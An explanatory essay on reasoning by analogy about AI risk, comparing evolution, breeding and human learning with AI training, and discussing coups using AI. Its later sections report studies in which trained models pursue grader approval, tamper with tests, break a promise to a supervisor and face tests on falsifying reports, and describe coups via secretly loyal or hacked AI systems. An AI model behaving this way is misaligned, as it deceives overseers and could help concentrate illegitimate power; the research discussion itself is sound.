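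The proponent goes first because she knows which resemblance she is relying on. The critic has to do more than name a difference, because differences are easy to find. If naming one were enough, the critic could defeat every argument by analogy, including the argument from frogs to people.

Hume seems to put the burden on the person drawing the analogy. His character Philo says that "Every alteration of circumstances occasions a doubt concerning the event", and thinks new experiments are needed to prove the alteration unimportant. Bartha requires only that we have no compelling reason to deny that the connection could extend to the target. The two standards suit conclusions of different strength, since Philo is discussing what it takes to be certain and Bartha what it takes for an idea to deserve investigation.

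Most claims about AI fall somewhere between, and there a difference that nobody has shown to be critical can still weaken the argument. Take the listener whose *r* is 0.6, whose *s* is 0.8 and whose baseline is 0.2, and suppose she had not considered the genome before. The critic persuades her only that there is a 30 per cent chance that the genome is critical. Her *r* falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and her probability for unintended goals falls from 0.56 to about 0.45. This is a reasonable response to an unresolved objection. It would be unreasonable to drop to 0.2, or to stay at 0.56 because the critic had not proved the point.

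Bartha imagines an enthusiastic advocate presenting an analogy to a polite, moderately sceptical critic, and he lets the standard the advocate must meet vary with the setting. An advocate asking for a small research grant can leave more objections unanswered than one asking a government to rely on a forecast.

### Is biological risk a good comparison?

An online discussion shows what happens when people skip the proponent's first step. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, Manheim lists differences between the dangers of pathogens and those of AI and finds them "much more compelling than the analogies". One is what he calls the attack surface. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have been studied intensively in medicine, whereas an AI system could do harm through computer networks, infrastructure, political institutions or the economy. He also compares the means of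 limiting harm and the standards researchers follow.

Some commenters disputed the differences themselves. One pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that any immunologist would describe the field as well understood. A commenter named Steve made a more basic objection, that the post adds up the analogies and subtracts the disanalogies to get a "General Factor of Analogizability", and no such quantity exists. Whether two things are alike depends on what the comparison is for. Steve and David Manheim are almost identical if the subject is blood circulation across the animal kingdom, but probably not if it is their taste in films.

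Steve then imagined two conversations. In one, somebody argues that the world might fail to prepare for AI disasters even after a serious warning, because it has done too little about pandemics even after COVID-19. An opponent dismisses this by citing Manheim's post. But the attack surface of a virus has nothing to do with how governments respond to warnings, so the difference doesn't weaken this argument. In the other conversation, somebody says that spreading knowledge is always good and that developers should therefore release the most powerful AI openly. An opponent asks whether it would be good to publish a simple recipe for causing a pandemic. The recipe is a counterexample to "always" whether or not AI resembles a virus.

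Manheim answered that ideal reasoners might keep all this separate but that people don't. He accepts specific comparisons, such as the point that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against something that grows exponentially. He objects to general ones, such as "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". He has a good point, because someone who says this hasn't explained why the rules for pathogens work. Until she does, a critic can't show that a particular difference between AI and pathogens matters, so a general warning is a fair reply.

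His own post contains a good example of how a critic can use a mechanism to judge whether a difference matters. He writes that researchers who handle pathogens generally agree with the safety rules because the rules also protect the researchers themselves. AI researchers do not risk infection from the models they train. If self-protection is why the rules work, this difference is critical for anyone who expects AI researchers to accept similar rules just as willingly, but it hardly affects the proposal to impose such rules by law and inspect the laboratories.

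The post ends by calling the differences a reminder and a caution, which is milder than its title. Manheim was also willing to change the title to say that the analogy is "often" unhelpful. By then he and Steve disagreed more about how far to trust other people to use analogies than about the analogies themselves.

### When nobody knows the mechanism

The critic has less to show when the mechanism in the source case is unknown. It is not her fault that she cannot say which part of the mechanism depends on the difference she points to.

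Bartha discusses how archaeologists interpret rock art by analogy with the San peoples of southern Africa, among whom certain images symbolise religious ideas and hallucinatory experiences. Archaeologists have used this to interpret similar images made by direct ancestors of the San about 3,000 years ago and by painters in European caves 20,000 or more years ago. No one has a good general account of why people use these images this way. So a critic of the European interpretation may fairly object that the painters lived on another continent in a very different period, since the connection between the images and their meaning might depend on any of the things that separate the painters from the San. This kind of objection is much weaker against the interpretation of the older San art, because the San may have inherited both the practice and its meaning from their ancestors.

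A proponent who lacks a mechanism can partly make up for it with many varied similarities. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path, noise and power to melt metals. Pointed pieces of metal attract electricity in the laboratory, and he suggested that they would probably attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to points. But so many similarities of such different kinds suggested that lightning and electricity were the same thing, and so would share their other properties. If a critic had objected that lightning was much too large for the comparison, Franklin could have answered only with the test he proposed: "Let the experiment be made."

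Ignorance of the target, by contrast, can leave an analogy worth pursuing. Before anyone understood atoms, some nineteenth-century physicists supposed that they give off light at fixed frequencies much as a tuning fork gives off sound, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The physicists understood how a tuning fork works, but nobody knew enough about atoms to name a critical difference. In Bartha's view, the analogy therefore remained worth pursuing until there was convincing evidence that the ratios did not exist. The analogy was wrong, so passing his test is not a strong reason for confidence.

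Biologists understand well why selection favours drives that get results, but they know much less about how a genome gives rise to a particular drive. A critic who objects to the evolution comparison by pointing to the genome can therefore reasonably ask for some leeway on the details. She should get less if she denies that selection works on results.

### The extrapolator's circle

The division of work also has a problem that neither side can fix by being more careful. To know whether a difference is critical, people need to know how the target works, but if they knew that, they could draw their conclusion about the target without the analogy.

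Toxicologists test substances on rats when they cannot test them on people. The results are informative only if rats and people react to the substance in similar ways, and the most direct way to establish that would be to test it on people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extending causal findings from one population to another, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls this familiar problem the extrapolator's circle.

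General knowledge that covers both cases can support an analogy without assuming its conclusion. When Galileo saw bright points appear on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, he compared them to mountain tops that catch the sun while the plains below are still in shadow. He could do this without already knowing that the Moon had mountains, because he needed to assume only that sunlight travels in straight lines there as it does here, and he had good independent reason to think so. But Bartha holds that many useful analogies start without a known law of this kind, and that people often find the law only because the analogy led them to look for it.

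Steel's own solution is to learn the mechanism in the source in detail and then compare only the stages where the two cases are most likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce, readily causes liver cancer in rats, while mice are highly resistant to it. The poison does its damage after the liver converts it into a form that binds to DNA, and mice are unusually good at making that form harmless before it binds. Researchers can study this step in human liver cells without poisoning anyone, and at this step people resemble rats more than mice, which suggests that rats are the better guide. The comparison requires some knowledge of the target, but much less than a full account of how the poison affects people.

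For AI, the equivalent would be to examine single steps of the supposed mechanism. Researchers can train several models to earn the same reward and check whether they behave alike in unfamiliar conditions. If they behave differently, then one part of the evolution mechanism is present in at least these models, namely that different drives can get equally good results. This would not show what a much more capable system will want, and by the logic of the additive fallacy, the step might matter more or less in such a system.

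### A nitpick or a fatal objection?

The same circularity underlies an argument on an internet forum about the human taste for ice cream. One participant quoted the claim that trained minds come to care about odd correlates of what their training rewarded, as humans developed elaborate tastes in food instead of a desire for whatever best serves their genes. He answered that evolution does not grow minds but "grows hyperparameters for minds". Hyperparameters are the settings, such as network size or learning speed, that developers choose before training starts. He added that people like ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding, and that the human case is much less alarming when seen this way.

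Another participant called this "a nitpick that isn't really relevant to the point of the analogy", which he took to be only that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it. He agreed that it was a poor argument to say that AI systems will not share their developers' goals because humans do not share evolution's "goal". He distinguished that argument from using evolution to draw attention to features of AI training that might lead to unwanted goals. The critic replied that the difference between evolution and AI training was extremely relevant, because lessons carry over only between processes with enough causal structure in common.

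The critic and his opponent were judging the same difference against different conclusions. If the claim is that selecting for something does not always produce a mind that wants it, human beings are a sufficient example, however gradient descent works. If the claim is that AI training will probably produce unwanted goals, the critic has met the requirement of the second step by saying which part of the mechanism the difference affects. In his account, people learn the tastes in question during their lifetimes, and evolution only set the conditions for that learning. His opponent then has to answer this point rather than call it a nitpick. A third participant did so by accepting the difference and rebuilding the argument on the way people learn within their lives.

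The opponent was left arguing that evolution helps people notice certain features of AI training, and that they can then forget evolution and think about the training directly. On that view the comparison is an illustration, so pointing to the genome cannot refute it, but it is also not evidence for whatever people believe after examining the training.

Later in the thread, the critic argued that fairly little knowledge of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is enough to make the evolution comparison useless as a guide. Someone else agreed that enough detailed knowledge would do this, but thought it very unclear whether anyone had enough yet. They disagreed about how much people know about the target of the analogy, deep learning. The more people know about it, the less their estimates depend on *r*, and a difference between evolution and gradient descent then matters to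 them only as a fact about gradient descent.

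## Evolution and gradient descent: does the genome bottleneck break the comparison?

People draw two separate conclusions about AI from human evolution, and critics often use the genome bottleneck against both. The first is about goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use contraception to show that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it. The second, from an older argument by Soares, is about speed. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft with very little genetic change, and he thinks a learner inside an AI system may likewise outpace the training process that built it. He calls this the sharp left turn. In his account, the AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable stop working.

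Hardly anyone disputes the mild form of the claim about goals ("need not"), but the book also makes a stronger claim, that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

### How narrow the bottleneck is

The human genome has three billion bases, which take up about 750 megabytes at two bits each. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

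*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that a full description of the brain's wiring would be at least a million times too long to fit in the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes hold rules for growing connections rather than a list of them, and experience refines the result.

Critics of the evolution comparison think the genome bottleneck explains why human drives are so rough. Selection could make sugar taste good, but it had no way to put the idea of inclusive genetic fitness into a newborn's head. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome of reasonable size could make an organism reliably want something so abstract, whatever its upbringing. If so, selection's failure to instill that goal is weak evidence about whether AI developers could, since they adjust the equivalent of the brain itself.

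Zador also suggested that the bottleneck may be useful. When the genome has no room for a separate circuit for every task, selection should favour circuits that serve many tasks. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) similarly predicts that brains under tight genetic limits should consist largely of reusable modules. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) provides some experimental support. In its experiments, a small network served as a "genome" that generated the weights of a larger one. The larger network did as well on two kinds of puzzle as a directly trained network, even though its weights were far more compressed. However, these networks were small, and the result concerns how efficiently they solve puzzles, not what they pursue.

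Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to friendship. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive. A genome has no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that made people real friends were the simpler solution. A model trained by gradient descent can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, including those of someone who only appears friendly. On this account, the missing bottleneck removes a reason to hope for kind AI.

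Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, answers that neural networks generalise at all because training tends to find simple functions that fit the data. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some such bias but think it is much weaker than selection's. If so, the bottleneck had two opposite effects on human goals. It kept selection from instilling the aim of leaving descendants, and it favoured sincere versions of the drives that selection could instil. We can't tell from the bottleneck's size in megabytes which effect matters more for a network without one.

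### Learning that died with the learner

In the best-known argument against the sharp left turn, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) points out that the members of any species learn throughout their lives, but that in most species everything they have learned is lost when they die. Only a slight change in the mix of genes reaches the next generation.

Pope roughly estimates how much learning was wasted before human culture. If a brain makes two updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while selection makes one. Culture saved some of that learning because people could teach their children. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still have gathered information about 100,000 times as fast as selection did. Pope attributes the human leap to culture preserving learning that had previously been lost.

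AI developers don't waste learning in this way. They put most of their computing power into one long training run, and what the model learns stays in its weights. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old run would save little. So an AI system couldn't make a comparable gain by starting to keep learning that was previously lost. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers can learn nothing about their own cars from this.

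Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed with Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Pope had acknowledged that AI progress might become very fast if AI systems did AI research or sought out their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks these processes look very similar to people working out how to teach one another, which Pope says caused the human leap. Pope replied that neither process would unlock learning on nearly the same scale. He added that the sharp left turn requires both fast progress and the failure of safety methods, and that fast progress does not by itself make those methods fail.

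They also disagreed about whether human history is evidence for a sharp left turn. Mowshowitz imagined a world in which civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress and people consciously pursued their genetic fitness. He argued that anyone who saw that history would worry less about a sharp left turn, so people who see the opposite should worry more. Pope replied that such a world was close to impossible, given how selection and learning work, so he learned nothing new from the actual history.

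Some invented numbers show that each of them has a point. Suppose a listener gives a probability of 0.3 to the idea that powerful learning processes generally undergo sharp left turns. Suppose also that if the idea is true, humans were bound to undergo one. The strength of the evidence then depends on how likely the human leap was if the idea is false. Soares's argument works only if that figure is close to zero, in which case the leap makes the idea almost certain. If the figure is 0.5, the listener's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.46. If it is 0.95, because lost learning and the arrival of culture would have produced the leap anyway, her probability rises only to 0.31. In every case, a history without a leap would have cut her probability to zero. So Mowshowitz is right that such a history would have been strong evidence against the idea, but it doesn't follow that the actual history is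 strong evidence for it.

Mowshowitz later conceded that if mechanisms of this kind so thoroughly determined human history, people should stop citing that history and discuss the mechanisms. But he thought most people find them far from obvious until they look at what happened. Someone who had never considered why humans advanced so fast does learn something from the example, though mostly about mechanisms that she must then look for in AI.

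The small size of the genome matters little to Pope's argument. Even with a genome a thousand times larger, animals would have lost what they learned when they died if they still had no way to write it into the genome. That loss is the critical difference, and it nearly removes the human case as evidence for a sharp left turn. A chatbot similarly loses a method it worked out in a conversation when the conversation ends, but newer training methods are changing this, and the amount lost is tiny next to a lifetime of learning. A listener who accepts Pope's account of the human leap might reasonably put the carry-over probability at 0.05. Her estimate then depends almost entirely on her baseline, including what she thinks will happen when AI systems do AI research.

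### Whether gradient descent can do better than selection

The claim about goals faces different objections, one of which concerns the human side of the comparison. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that selection favours the spread of traits, not of DNA molecules. If it favoured the molecules, cells could easily raise their fitness by making spare copies of their DNA. It adds that most people want a future with descendants who resemble them, and that the drives that supposedly went astray built an industrial civilisation that multiplied the population. A forum member replied that people have far more children than chance would produce and far fewer than they could. That seems fair, and it makes humans a milder example of failure than the usual account suggests.

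Most objections, however, concern AI training. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, start from the genome bottleneck and liken selection to training an algorithm that then trains a network. Unsurprisingly, someone who knows only the outer algorithm's objective can't predict the network's quirks. This is little evidence about how well developers can predict a network when they know the data and objective they trained it on.

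Pope draws a related conclusion about contraception. People today learned their tastes from modern experience, not on the savannah. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore like two models trained on different data, and a difference between them does not show how one model will behave after it leaves training. Mowshowitz didn't find this reassuring. He said that if the result depends so heavily on the details of the data, developers who keep changing the data and methods for ever more capable systems have plenty to worry about.

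Critics also argue that training is faster than evolution and gives developers more choice over what to correct. Reinforcement learning can correct a model after each attempt at a task, rather than once a generation. When a model does something bad, developers can add thousands of examples that discourage it, whereas a breeder would have to wait for a helpful mutation to spread. In *My Objections to We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Pope notes that selection could not have discouraged a taste for ice cream, because the ancestral environment had none. Developers can penalise equivalent behaviour in a model. Simplicia adds that selection depended only on which genes spread, while a language model learns from billions of examples of the output its developers want.

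Her opponent Doomimir thinks none of this is relevant, because evolution is the only case we have of an outer process producing a general intelligence, and that intelligence did not adopt the process's measure of success as its own goal. His argument depends only on the process scoring outward results and on more than one set of motives being able to score well. Both are true of gradient descent. It changes every weight, but the score still depends on what the model does. A model that wants to help and a model that wants approval may give the same answers throughout training, in which case every update that rewards one will also reward the other. Shorter feedback loops do not reveal the difference either, unless someone tests a situation in which the two models behave differently.

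The bottleneck therefore does not weaken the mild claim. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts it, as does the researcher Steven Byrnes, who is otherwise sceptical of the evolution analogy. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* he says that a model trained with a reward function will not necessarily have the goal of maximising it, and that evolution is a perfectly good example of this.

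The forecast that AI systems probably will acquire unintended goals is more vulnerable to this difference. In human evolution, several sets of drives got equally good results, and the genome bottleneck kept selection from reaching the accurate aim. Gradient descent largely avoids the bottleneck, since a language model has the concepts of honesty, welfare and what its developers want before anyone starts to shape its behaviour. But training can still reach the wrong aims. The listener who began with a carry-over probability of 0.6 might lower it to 0.4. With her other figures unchanged, at 0.8 if the mechanism operates and 0.2 if it doesn't, her probability of unintended goals falls from 0.56 to 0.44. That is a sizeable drop, though much smaller than the one for the sharp left turn.

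### Breeders and teachers

Some critics accept that AI training resembles a familiar process but say that evolution is the wrong one. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training models from human feedback, considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy because people can shape machine learning deliberately. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay that way across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of these humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond that range.

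A later forum post develops the comparison with dogs. Breeders chose the dogs' surroundings and the standard of success, as developers choose the text and rewards used to train AI models. Dogs now have stronger hormonal responses to human faces than wolves do, and lower stress hormone levels. The writer admits that a superintelligent dog might be devoted to its owners and still decide to replace them with better ones.

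Breeding has also produced some unpleasant surprises. Doomimir mentions that when experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies whose neighbours laid fewer. The geneticist William Muir avoided this by selecting whole cages instead of single birds, which supports Simplicia's view that such surprises mainly catch people who have not thought carefully about what they are selecting for.

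One of Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues replied to the breeding comparison with an example about tigers. Tigers are bright orange because the animals they hunt cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection acted on what the prey could see, so nothing opposed a colour that is glaring to human eyes. Developers, too, can shape only the traits they check. Breeders start with an animal they know well, whereas a network starts from random weights, so he expects more traits to drift unnoticed. This is a good reason to doubt that breeding shows AI to be safe. It is less clear that it makes natural selection the better comparison again, since nobody was checking any traits during natural selection.

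Byrnes prefers the comparison with learning within one human life, because he thinks evolution mostly designed the learning algorithm. Barnett and colleagues agree. They argue that someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in this case you do get what you train for. The example is convincing about opinions but less so about conduct, since many medieval merchants knew the Church banned usury and still charged interest, hiding it in currency exchanges.

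| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Human learning | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Genes | One brain's connections | One network's weights |
| Who sets the standard of success | Nobody | The breeder | Partly inborn drives, partly other people | The developers |
| Who chooses the surroundings | Nobody | The breeder | Partly parents and teachers | The developers |
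| Starting point | An existing species | A familiar animal | A brain with inborn drives | Random weights |

Human learning matches AI training well in the first row and less well in the others. Much of what feels rewarding to a person is inborn, including some cruelty and cheating that parents have to work against. Developers can choose an AI's reward, though they can also choose it badly. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* lists further differences, such as that people do not stop learning when a training phase ends and that no child reads the whole internet. Another participant in the discussion with Byrnes thought evolution might become the better comparison if future AI systems did much of their learning after training, because gradient descent would then be building a learner, as evolution did.

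Both rival sources suggest that a process in which someone controls the standard gets closer to the intended result than natural selection did. Neither suggests that such a process fully achieves that result, and students deceive their teachers fairly often.

### What trained models come to pursue

Researchers no longer need these comparisons to find out whether models trained to score well come to pursue something else. In an early and much-cited case, a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned instead to run to the right, where the coin usually was. Recent work has looked at reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring, for instance by tampering with the tests its code is supposed to pass.

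The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research. It tested whether models learn to please the automatic grader instead of doing what people intend. The two are impossible to tell apart while the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

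The researchers generated thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. In the other set, they swapped these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the grader's preferred style from its own documents, the model was following the grader. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies could not just imitate what they had read. As a check, the researchers also built three models, each to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, although it struggled with the model built to please users.

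They then tested four snapshots from a training run of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The run included no safety training. As training went on, the model sided more and more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then faced a task it could finish only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, but only 9 per cent of the time when those preferences were swapped. An early snapshot broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The late snapshot was also much more sensitive to the swap than the early one in a test that tempted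 the model to falsify a regulatory report.

Reward hacking also spread beyond the tasks on which models learned it. The researchers took a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. On a harmless question of coding style, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The same comparison for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave shifts of 15 and 2 points. Højmark and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 in which training on open reward hacking made models behave worse in unrelated situations, an effect related to emergent misalignment. Telling a model during training that the exploit is allowed reduces this spread but does not reliably stop it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats reward hacking as more than a collection of local bugs.

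The o3 results call for caution because the snapshots had no safety training, the beliefs were artificial, and the rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. The method also doesn't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. But similar signs have appeared elsewhere. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 increasingly distinguished, internally, between tasks that were easier and harder to exploit as training went on. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

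These findings support the claim about goals, but they differ somewhat from the human case. Humans do not pursue what selection rewarded, whereas the late o3 snapshot did pursue what it believed the grader rewarded. In a narrow sense, training for a high score produced a model that went after high scores, but the developers did not get the behaviour that the scores were meant to stand for. Ancestral humans could not have failed in this way because they had no concept of genetic fitness, while a language model has a concept of graders. The missing genome bottleneck probably makes this kind of failure easier, even though it makes the human kind less likely.

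For present models, then, the analogy adds little to the estimate. The critic in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* observes that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties. That is a sensible starting point for guessing about the next war, but it would be an absurd way to estimate the casualties of a war already under way, when there are reports from it. Suppose the experiments raise our listener's baseline from 0.2 to 0.5. With a carry-over probability of 0.4, her estimate becomes 0.62, and the comparison with evolution accounts for only 0.12 of that. Before the experiments, it accounted for 0.24 out of 0.44.

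The case is different for far more capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the friendly behaviour of present models as poor evidence, because developers trained them to behave that way, and they say the real test comes when an AI is strong enough to resist correction. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss any good behaviour like this. By the same reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They also expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control only in some circumstances, and people can find and fix problems. Evolution is still some evidence about far more capable systems, because it produced drives that served their purpose until the surroundings changed. But it is only one example, and nobody was able to examine a middle period while it was under way.

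Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that nobody can predict in practice which preferences training will produce, and researchers have started to test this on a small scale. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 simple agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one shape and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them new to it. They gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of new pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a preference from the first stage of training often outlasted a second stage that no longer rewarded it. The agents acquired goals that nobody had chosen for them, but a model with a few adjustable parameters could predict those goals from the agents'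 training history, even for kinds of training that the researchers had not used to build it. Nobody has yet made such predictions for a language model.

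## Differences that make the conclusion stronger

Microbes live in Antarctic lakes under permanent ice. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay argued from them that Mars might have, or might once have had, simple life. Mars today is bitterly cold, like Antarctica, but 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer and so less like Antarctica. That difference strengthens the case for past life on Mars, because cold makes life harder and the microbes live in the lakes in spite of it.

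The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against the psychologist Dedre Gentner's influential theory of analogy. On her theory, an inference is more plausible the more fully the relations in the source match those in the target. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica more fully than ancient Mars does, because both are freezing, so the theory ranks the worse candidate higher. It doesn't distinguish matching features that help the outcome from those that hinder it.

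An a fortiori argument (Latin for "from the stronger") concludes that what is true of the source applies even more strongly to the target, because the difference between them favours the conclusion. For example, if a seven-year-old girl can lift a suitcase, her father probably can too, and the difference in their ages supports that conclusion.

The microbes suggest that ancient Mars was at least as suitable for life as a frozen lake, other things being equal, but they don't show how much more suitable it was. They don't support the bolder kind of inference that Sion (2023) describes in *The Logic of Analogy*, in which a thing that has more of one property has proportionately more of another.

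### A rule from the law of precedent

Judges reason in a similar way when an earlier decision binds them. The philosopher John Horty has given this a formal version, which he calls the a fortiori model. It describes each case as a list of factors, each of which favours one side or the other. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, set out the rule. Write *W* for the factors that favour the side that won the old case and *L* for the factors that favour the side that lost. The old case forces the same result in a new one if

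*W*(old) ⊆ *W*(new) and *L*(new) ⊆ *L*(old).

In words, the new case has every factor that favoured the winner before, and no factor against the winner that the old case lacked.

Their example is a family in which the parents try to decide consistently who may have ice cream. On Monday, Max had folded his clothes but had been inattentive in class, and his mother let him have ice cream. The cases below are variations on this example.

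| New case | For ice cream | Against | Does Monday's decision force a yes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max on Tuesday | Folded clothes, handed in homework | Inattentive | Yes |
| Max on Wednesday | Folded clothes | Nothing | Yes |
| Max on Thursday | Folded clothes, handed in homework, made bed | Inattentive, interrupted the teacher | No |
| Emma on Thursday | Made bed | Nothing | No |

"No" in the last column means only that the parents are free to decide either way. Max has done more on Thursday than he did on Monday, but a single new factor against him is enough to free the parents, because the rule does not weigh good behaviour against bad.

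Emma's case looks unfair because she has done nothing wrong, but the rule provides no way to count making a bed as equal to folding clothes. Prakken and van Woerkom discuss a version that adds broader descriptions. If the parents record that Max and Emma both tidied their rooms, Monday's decision covers her too. They also discuss a version with degrees, in which making the bed tidies a room more than folding clothes does, and interrupting a teacher is worse than not paying attention. A child who behaves better than Max at home but worse at school still falls outside the precedent.

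The rule needs some care outside the law. Parents who want to be consistent treat an earlier decision as settled, but an event may have been a fluke. If something unlikely happened once, it is still unlikely to happen in a case with slightly better odds.

### What the argument needs

Horty's rule assumes that everybody agrees which side each factor favours, but people arguing about Mars or AI often disagree about this. The soil of Mars contains perchlorates, salts that are poisonous to many organisms but also keep water liquid well below its usual freezing point. They are a real difference from an Antarctic lake, but that difference cannot strengthen the argument until someone works out which side it favours.

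A factor can also reverse its effect at extremes. Warmth helps microbes only up to a point. The surface of Venus, at around 460 degrees Celsius, is also warmer than Antarctica, but it is a hopeless place to look for microbes.

Factors can also interact. The air on Mars is now so thin that ice mostly turns straight into vapour when it warms, so warming the planet without thickening its air would do little to produce a lake. Early Mars is a better candidate for lakes partly because it probably had more air as well as more warmth.

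Finally, the target may contain something new that counts against the conclusion. Life from elsewhere on Earth could colonise the Antarctic lakes, but Mars may never have had any life to colonise its own. The comparison is therefore better evidence that ancient Mars could have supported microbes than that it had any.

### Soldiers who would not refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make an argument with the same structure as the one about Mars. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, although the plotters needed people to carry them out. Soldiers often refuse to take part, and mature democracies rarely face even an attempt, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson and colleagues consider a future in which robots can fully replace soldiers. A leader whose robots obeyed only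 him would not need to persuade anybody, so a coup should be easier than when plotters depended on willing soldiers.

Whether obedience helps a coup depends on who is plotting. Robots that always obey the head of state would help a president abolish elections, but they would be a serious obstacle to a colonel trying to overthrow the president, since he could not persuade them to join him as he might persuade a battalion. The a fortiori argument therefore works best for people who already have command. Anyone else would have to get control of the robots another way, and Davidson and colleagues suggest hacking them or having them built with a secret loyalty.

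Refusal may also matter less than it seems. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups by what soldiers expect one another to do. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most join whoever seems to be winning. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have won, or call the senior officers together, tell them that everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because the rest don't know how many are on each side.

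On this account, plotters benefit when soldiers do not know one another's views. AI forces that could quickly and reliably check one another's intentions might be harder to bluff, which would help the government. But Davidson thinks a plot could succeed with 10 per cent of the systems secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90 per cent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The effect of replacing soldiers with AI therefore depends on what the systems outside the plot would do.

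The most important reply is that developers can build AI systems to refuse. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, a document that Anthropic uses to train its models, compare Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. They want it to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, notes that this is unusual, since people normally extend this kind of respect for conscience only to soldiers, doctors and the like.

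If military systems were trained this way, they would have a safeguard against coups that many human armies lack, and the history of coups would no longer settle the matter. The claim that "AI soldiers would not refuse" is a prediction about what people will build, so its defenders have to argue for it.

Davidson and colleagues do argue for it. They don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they recommend training systems to obey the law. But they give several reasons why this might not happen:

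- Heads of state have an interest in systems that put their orders first, and enough authority to push for them.
- Developers might train a system to follow both the law and the head of state without telling it which comes first.
- In a war, an army might deploy systems that nobody had checked properly.

Anthropic's document covers the models it offers for general use, and a model made for an army could have quite different training.

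Even if an AI system and a soldier would both disobey an unlawful order, the system might do so less reliably. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to know less than a human officer about their situation and to be easier to deceive. A system trained on the letter of the law might also accept a loophole that officers would not take seriously, and a leader could use powerful AI advisers to search for one. The system would be harder to pressure in one way, though, because nobody could threaten its family.

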